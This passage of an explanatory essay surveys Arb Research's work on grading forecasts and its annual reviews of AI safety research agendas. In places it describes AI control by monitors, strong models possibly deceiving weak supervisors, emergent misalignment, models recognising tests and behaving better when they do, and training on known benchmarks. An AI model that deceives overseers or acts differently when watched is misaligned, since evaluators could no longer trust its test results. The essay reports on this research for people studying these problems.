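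Graders marked each prediction as correct, incorrect or ambiguous. They also noted whether it concerned technology alone or its effects on the economy or culture, and rated its difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 ("prescient, no trend to go off"). Most predictions had no date, so Arb usually assigned them the average time span of the same author's dated predictions.

For example, Asimov wrote in 1964 that by 2014 people would use the screen of a phone for "studying documents and photographs and reading passages from books", as well as for seeing the person they called. Arb graded this prediction as correct, purely about technology, and difficult (4 or 5). It also had a definite date, so it belongs in the strictest group in the table below. The table shows the share of predictions made at least 30 years ahead that came true, excluding ambiguous ones.

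| Writer | All predictions | Technology only | Difficult | Difficult, technology only, dated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 44% (23 of 52) | 73% (11 of 15) | 48% (10 of 21) | 83% (5 of 6) |
| Clarke | 47% (129 of 277) | 51% (85 of 167) | 58% (14 of 24) | 55% (6 of 11) |
| Heinlein | 32% (19 of 60) | 41% (14 of 34) | 6% (1 of 17) | 0% (0 of 1) |

The overall figures exclude ambiguous cases. If those count as failures, the figures fall to 35% for Asimov, 40% for Clarke and 28% for Heinlein.

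Karnofsky thinks this record is fine. Asimov impressed him, and Clarke seemed solid though less bold. He found Heinlein unserious, because several of Heinlein's hits were just predictions that impossible things, such as time travel, would not happen. Karnofsky argues that all three were guessing off the cuff, whereas recent forecasts about AI draw on surveys of researchers and thousands of hours of analysis, so they should do better. Even if they do no better, he thinks a hit rate like Asimov's, or perhaps even Heinlein's, would be enough reason to take the idea of a most important century seriously.

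Karnofsky acknowledges that a hit rate means little unless you know how hard the predictions were. The difficulty ratings are the weakest part of the data. Graders assigned them decades later, when they could see what had happened, and the label for the top rating, "prescient", practically implies that the prediction came true. Asimov and Clarke both did better on their difficult predictions than on their predictions overall, whereas a good measure of difficulty should show the reverse. This could be chance, since the numbers are small, but hindsight could also explain it. Karnofsky, who was Arb's client, also thought Arb was wrong to lower the difficulty rating to 3 for Clarke's prediction that satellites would let people do business from Tahiti as easily as from London.

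The other grades were also open to revision, and Arb offered $5 for every cell of the data that it changed because of a reader's correction. Heinlein had predicted that a giant radar net and an electronic "brain" would control all aircraft across a continent. The published data listed this as correct, apparently because of autopilots. After an objection from a reader who considered the prediction a complete miss, Arb's data collector agreed to change the grade to ambiguous.

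Dan Luu, a software engineer and essayist, judged futurists much more harshly in September 2022. He took names from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and found that all had poor records. Many of their predictions were too vague or too far ahead to grade. Where he could give a score, the inventor Ray Kurzweil got 7% right, the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and the futurist Patrick Dixon 10%. Luu blames a habit of applying one big idea, such as exponential growth, to subjects the predictor barely understands. The people he found more accurate knew their fields deeply and tended to learn from their errors, although he admits he chose them from memory, which could bias the comparison.

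Luu and Karnofsky disagree partly because they looked at different people. Luu scored professional futurists, while Karnofsky deliberately chose writers who were famous for something else. This may not entirely remove the selection problem, since science fiction that ages badly is less likely to stay famous. But how strictly the predictions are graded matters at least as much. Kurzweil's admirers credit him with 86% accuracy on a list of his predictions, while Luu graded the same list at 7%. Other assessments Karnofsky cites found that Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 were right about as often as wrong, and that those for 2019 were wrong almost three times as often as right. Because grades for the same list can differ this much, comparing Luu's percentages with Arb's is not much use.

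Luu and Karnofsky also asked different questions. Luu asked which methods of prediction work, and he makes a good case against applying a single trend to everything. Karnofsky asked whether thoughtful people can make interesting long-range predictions with a reasonable chance of being right, and Arb's data suggest that some can. That is far from enough reason to trust a forecast about AI transforming the world. Predictions about phones and Mars probes are much smaller claims, and nobody knows whether forecasters would be right as often about larger ones.

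More track records would help, but Arb's method is expensive. In January 2025 Jonny Spicer, of the forecasting organisation Sage, wrote in *Who's track record of AI predictions would you like to see evaluated?* that he was trying to automate it with language models. Spicer's *Automating Arb's Big Three Report* describes a trial on a single newspaper article by Asimov. OpenAI's o1 model found 10 of the 14 predictions Arb had found, and gave 7 of those 10 the same grade as Arb. Of the four it missed, two concerned fertility, which it may not have counted as technology, and two concerned space, which it may have merged with similar predictions. An older model, GPT-4o, was too erratic, finding from 6 to 17 predictions in the same text.

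Ten matched predictions are too few to say how well this works. Spicer also adjusted his instructions to bring the model's grades closer to Arb's, so some of the agreement comes from that adjustment. He did not try to rate difficulty, the part that most needs a second opinion, or to automate the collection of texts, which had taken five of Arb's eight weeks. OpenAI has since replaced both models, and newer ones would probably do better.

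### Metaculus questions and AI Safety Camp

The three novelists were hard to grade because they rarely said what would make a prediction correct. Metaculus, a website that collects and scores the public's forecasts, has to define this in advance for each question. Leech, Yagudin, Nuño Sempere and David Mathers drew up a list of key questions about AI, and an analyst at Metaculus developed some of them for forecasting. The resulting series launched in March 2024, according to the EA Forum, and its subjects included leading AI models, the safety teams at AI companies and the European Union's AI Act.

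Arb has also evaluated AI Safety Camp, where Leech first did safety research. In *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)*, Holton and Yagudin (2024) argue that a short camp for newcomers does the most good by producing researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field. They surveyed and tracked past participants and estimate that 5–10% plausibly become AI safety researchers.

The camp's organisers commissioned the report, and Arb's two directors had both attended the camp. Holton, who had no connection with the camp, led the investigation, and one of the organisers says that Leech deliberately stood back. But Yagudin co-wrote the report, and he, Leech and the organisers were all invited to comment before publication. The report's conflict-of-interest note discloses that both directors were alumni with friends in the community, but omits that Leech had reviewed the camp's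 applicants until 2022.

In *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, an appeal for donations, the organisers quoted a preliminary estimate from Arb that the camp creates one new AI safety researcher for every $12,000 to $30,000 of funding. That figure depends heavily on how many of those researchers would have entered the field without the camp, which is hard to learn by asking participants.

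## Annual reviews of AI safety research and stated views

On 27 November 2023, Leech and a co-author who posts as Stag published *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety*, a list of every research agenda (a line of work with a shared aim and method) they could find. At the time, newcomers to AI safety had no easy way to find out who was working on what. Most overviews of the field were too outdated to help, and Leech complained that nobody kept track of which ideas researchers had dropped or renamed, or why.

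Leech included every agenda he had heard of that at least one person had recently worked on. He and Stag sorted most of them under four headings (understanding existing models, controlling them, getting AI to solve the problem, and theory) and put the apparently dead ones in an appendix called the "graveyard". They warned that the post probably contained more than ten false claims and encouraged readers to point them out.

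By January 2025 Leech had written or co-written 13 LessWrong posts under the username technicalities, on subjects from self-help to emergency response teams. The first edition of the review had the highest score. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5,000 grant to Arb for an updated version. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, the second edition, came out on 29 December 2024 and added Stephen McAleese, David Mathers and a user called "jordinne" as co-authors. The team spent about an hour on each entry.

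Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* followed a year later. The team spent about two hours on each entry, built a website for the review, and made the data and code public. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, funded it. A fourth edition would be due around the end of 2026 on the same timetable, but the team told a commenter that they were thinking of updating the review continuously instead.

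### How Arb made the 2025 edition

The 2025 edition covers the twelve months to 30 November 2025. Arb defines AI safety as any technical work meant to stop future AI systems from having large unintended bad effects on the world. This definition excludes misuse, policy, computer security and AI rights. The team used only public sources, mostly papers and blog posts, and admits it mostly found work that is already easy to write a paper about.

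They first gathered links to every paper on the preprint site arXiv with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in its title or abstract, and to everything there by about 120 safety researchers. They added all LessWrong posts about AI and all posts on its companion site for alignment research, the Alignment Forum. They also used conference pages, other people's reading lists and, less systematically, a year of Twitter.

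After collecting about 300 links by hand, the team wrote software to gather the rest. A language model removed irrelevant links and proposed an agenda for each of the others. It missed things systematically, so the team reclassified by hand the links that the model had kept. Arb gives the size of the raw collection as both "2000+" and 3,300 links. The review has about 800 links, of which about 700 came from this collection, and the rest are probably links that the team added by hand.

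To group the papers, the team started from the previous year's list of agendas and split or merged them as they read. They also had a language model try to build a grouping from the papers, but weren't impressed by the result. The papers in an agenda may share a method, an aim, or just a group of people who work together. The team ended up with about 70 agendas, divided mainly into black-box work, on what a model does, and white-box work, on its internal workings. Ten friends then read a draft of about 80 pages, and the team asked 50 researchers to check the parts they knew best.

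Two hours per entry is very little for the larger agendas. The entry on red-teaming, where researchers attack models to find their faults, lists 57 pieces of work. Each would have got about two minutes, which is enough time to categorize a paper but too little to evaluate it.

### An example: weak-to-strong generalization

One example is the entry for weak-to-strong generalization, an agenda that aims to use weaker models to supervise stronger ones. Developers commonly train models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training steers the model towards the answers they prefer. This stops working well once the model's knowledge exceeds that of the people rating it. Researchers can study the same difficulty on a smaller scale by having a weak model supervise a strong one.

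Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2025), the website's version of the entry, describes the agenda's theory of change, or how its work would make AI safer, in three steps. Researchers find techniques that supervise superior models better than RLHF does, track whether those techniques fail as models improve, and then keep the stronger systems aligned by amplifying the weak supervision and measuring where it fails.

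The next two labels come from a scheme by the AI researcher Richard Ngo. The general approach is "engineering", which means improving a model's outputs by trial and error. Other agendas study how models behave, study the algorithms inside them, or develop concepts through mathematics and philosophy. The target case, meaning how hard alignment would have to be for the agenda to matter, is "average". Arb's notes on method define only optimistic, pessimistic and worst cases, and "average" seems to be another name for the optimistic one. In that case, a model's written reasoning matches its real reasoning, and deceiving anyone is hard for a model without practice.

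If the label is right, weak-to-strong generalization may fail in the situation that worries people most, where a strong model deceives its weak supervisor. The entry links to two criticisms, a paper arguing that this may happen and an essay on whether people can safely automate alignment research. Arb doesn't summarise either, so a reader can't tell from the entry how good the objections are.

Arb also guesses which basic problems an agenda would help with if it succeeded. The problems come from a 2023 list by the researcher David Dalrymple, known as davidad. For this agenda, Arb chose "Superintelligence can hack software supervisors". According to the website's *Orthodox Problems* (2025), 24 agendas aim to address the difficulty of specifying human values and only six aim to address the tendency of a goal-directed system to resist shutdown or correction, though the counts don't measure progress.

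The entry lists four papers as outputs. One of them, *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, seems from its title to count against the agenda, and Arb lists it as a criticism in the neighbouring entry on AIs that supervise other AIs. The entry omits a paper with "Weak to Strong Generalization" in its title, which appears only under a different heading. Readers looking up a subject in the review may therefore need to check the neighbouring entries too.

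### The staff estimates

Arb estimates that between 2 and 20 full-time equivalents (FTEs) work on weak-to-strong generalization. Ten people who each spend a fifth of their time on an agenda count as two FTEs. The team doesn't explain in its notes on method how it arrived at these figures.

The staffing estimates are poor evidence of growth. In 2023 Leech and Stag estimated that about 1,000 FTEs worked on "prosaic alignment", which they described as nudging models by optimising their output. The 2025 edition describes "iterative alignment" in almost the same way but gives a staff of more than 500 "in some sense". Arb thinks the field grows by about 20% a year, so the drop almost certainly comes from a different way of counting.

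Smaller figures can be wrong too. A researcher on the Learning-Theoretic Agenda, which attempts to build a mathematical theory of intelligent agents, wrote in 2023 that it had about two full-time employees and another major contributor, not the three to six in the review. The entries also should not be added up, since people and papers can appear in more than one. The figures are best used to tell a tiny agenda from a big one. For example, Steve Byrnes's project on the brain circuits behind social instincts has 1 to 5 FTEs, while red-teaming has over 100.

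### What changed between editions

The first edition had about 200 links, the second about 300 and the third about 800. Arb attributes the latest increase to searching harder as well as to growth in the field. If the field grew by 20%, that alone would have raised the count from 300 to 360, so searching harder probably accounts for most of the increase.

Model testing, or "evals", grew so large that it got its own top-level section in 2025. Arb also added sections on the big AI companies, on training data, on the written rules and characters that developers give their models, and on systems of many interacting AIs. The team grouped agendas more by type of solution and less by who leads them, and dropped the funding totals that many 2023 entries had.

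Some agendas in the graveyard later returned. In 2023 it included debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides so that a person can judge between them, with a note that the idea now went by other names. In 2025 debate had its own entry, with six outputs and backing from Google. Leech remarked in 2023 that the field's agendas had completely changed in the five years since he joined it, and he promised to check in 2028 whether they had changed again.

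In a new section on companies, Arb estimates that safety teams make up less than 5% of staff at the best of five large companies and less than 1% at the worst. It also averages three outside groups' safety scores for each company, and the averages range from 17% to 51%. It writes that the Chinese companies often don't try to be safe at all, but that academic safety research in China is growing.

### Criticism and corrections

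Many comments on the 2023 edition were about things Leech and Stag had missed or misfiled. The first version had no entry for what is now widely known as AI control, which involves putting an untrusted model inside layers of filters and monitors. They added one after Zach Stein-Perlman described the approach. When a researcher objected to their treatment of work on reverse engineering models by hand, they agreed and marked it "alive and well". Another commenter was puzzled to read that he had received $68,000, since the funder had turned him down, but weeks later the funder wrote to say he would get a grant.

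One commenter also objected to the review's terms, arguing that it misused "scalable oversight", which in the industry means the problem of giving a good training signal to very capable models. The commenter added that "prosaic alignment" originally meant aligning AI built with present-day methods, not one family of techniques. The 2025 edition uses "iterative alignment" as its main label instead.

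A broader complaint was that the review mainly covered projects LessWrong readers already knew. A commenter pointed to 16 academic projects funded by the US National Science Foundation. The reply was that only one of the researchers seemed to be doing work relevant to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-level ability in all areas. The commenter answered that Open Philanthropy's staff had helped evaluate the applications, so more of the projects were probably relevant. Nobody settled the point, but searching arXiv by keyword, as Arb did in 2025, should catch more work by academics outside the forum.

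Some readers wanted a deeper review that would set out exactly where researchers disagree. One of them, who had written about three critiques of other people's agendas, said each took around 100 hours. At that rate, 70 agendas would take 7,000 hours, or more than three years of full-time work. A shallow review is a reasonable alternative as long as readers don't treat it as an assessment.

The most serious complaint concerned the 2025 edition. A commenter from AE Studio, which works on overlooked alignment ideas, reported that all three titles listed in its entry were invented, although the links led to real work. The entry also cited a nonexistent criticism, with an obvious placeholder as its web address. The commenter suspected that a language model was responsible and wondered how many other entries had the same fault. When asked separately about AI assistance, the team replied that they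 had written the review themselves and had described how they used language models. Their notes say they gave the models one simple task at a time and watched the results closely. They evidently missed these errors, so it is safer to open a link before citing its title.

### Declared interests

In the 2023 edition, Leech disclosed that he often worked with ACS, a Prague research group, and with PIBBSS, a programme that brings researchers from other fields into AI safety. He had also worked with Team Shard, an alignment research group, and Arb had received an open-ended grant from the funder Lightspeed. He added that CHAI, a research centre covered in the review, had once bought him a burrito.

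ACS has its own entry in that edition. Leech also urges readers to donate to Lightspeed, among others, and discloses that it is one of Arb's funders. Coefficient Giving funded the 2025 review and also funds many of the agendas in it. These ties are a reason for caution about what Leech chose to include and how he described it, though they don't show that he favoured anyone, and someone with no ties to the field would have struggled to compile the list.

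### Leech's views on AI progress

Leech puts most of his opinions in editorials. The one for 2025 grew too long for the review, so he published it separately as *AI in 2025* on 7 December 2025. He mainly argues that AI became much more impressive over the year but not proportionally more useful. He thinks apparent progress mixes real gains in general ability with hidden contamination, benchmaxxing and "usemaxxing", his word for training a model hard on a few narrow tasks that people want done. He guesses, with low confidence, that each of the four accounts for 25% of the apparent progress. Arb's later research on semantic duplicates gives some support to the claim about contamination.

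However, the best figures Leech could find, taken together, showed progress in 2025 at least as fast as in earlier years. They came from three measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 39 tests and weights them by difficulty; ADeLe, which rates models on 18 abilities; and HCAST, which tracks how long a software task a model can handle. Leech was still not convinced, because developers are under intense pressure to do well on any known test. That objection doesn't apply to ADeLe, which he says escaped the pressure because nobody had heard of it.

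He also used ADeLe to check whether models' abilities had become more uneven. The spread between a model's abilities rose from 0.50 for GPT-3 to 0.89 for OpenAI's o3, and o3 was worse than its predecessor on two of the 18 abilities.

Much of the discussion under the essay was about reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check, such as mathematics and code. Leech doubted that this training helps much with other tasks, and guessed that less than 10% of the improvement carries over. One reader countered that Claude had got better at playing Pokémon, apparently without training on it. Leech suspected that developers train on any test people talk about, but said an explicit denial would change his mind. He accepted a denial that someone then found on the broadcast of Claude's games.

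Another reader said the essay badly understated how much programming had changed. Leech agreed and replied that he had already named coding as the exception. He also judged that AI's contributions to research mathematics as of December 2025 were new implications of existing facts and techniques. AI has advanced a great deal in mathematics since then.

Leech first wrote that informed people agreed AGI would arrive in 2 to 20 years. After a commenter objected that this consensus was mostly people deferring to industry leaders, he changed the sentence to refer only to famous people with a stake in the answer. He added that he was not confident himself.

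### Leech's views on alignment

In his 2023 editorial, Leech described the field's actual plan as throwing together a dozen methods that work on systems weaker than humans, and hoping. He also thought, with low confidence, that enough people were probably already working on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what a model is computing from its internal parts. Two years later he conceded that public interpretability tools sometimes worked "somewhat", but he thought developers were still following the same overall plan of piling up methods that everyone admits are individually weak.

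He objects that companies don't reveal which methods they combine, so outsiders can't tell whether the methods fail together. If three filters each miss 10% of attacks and their failures are unrelated, only 0.1% of attacks get past all three. If all three miss the same attacks, 10% get through.

Leech considers the great safety discovery of 2025 to be that bad behaviours are correlated in current models. Researchers found that training a model on one narrow kind of misconduct can make it behave badly in many other ways, an effect called emergent misalignment. He sees this as a serious security hole but good news overall, because a model that links bad behaviours together can perhaps be pushed towards good behaviour in general too. The finding also made him less sure that shaping a model's character is separate from, and less important than, aligning it.

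He was less sure how to interpret the newest models' behaviour in tests. They followed instructions better and refused more harmful requests, but they also showed awareness of being tested more often. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 58% of the time, against 22% for the earlier Opus 4.1. When Anthropic suppressed this awareness, Sonnet's rate of misbehaviour in artificial test scenarios rose from zero to between 1% and 9%. Good test results may therefore partly reflect awareness of the test.

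Test results that show models behaving badly are also open to doubt. Leech cites the writer Nostalgebraist, who argues that many tests read like bad fiction and prompt models to play the villain. Leech worries that papers about such tests could then enter the training data and reinforce the behaviour. He wanted to give a single figure for whether AI had become safer over the year, but concluded that he couldn't.

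On policy, Leech calls an off switch for AI the "really good idea", though he is unsure whether anyone would use it, or should. He also takes seriously treating AI systems more like people, for example by making agreements with them, because this might make them more cooperative. He wrote that the next edition of the review might need a category called "cut a deal with them".
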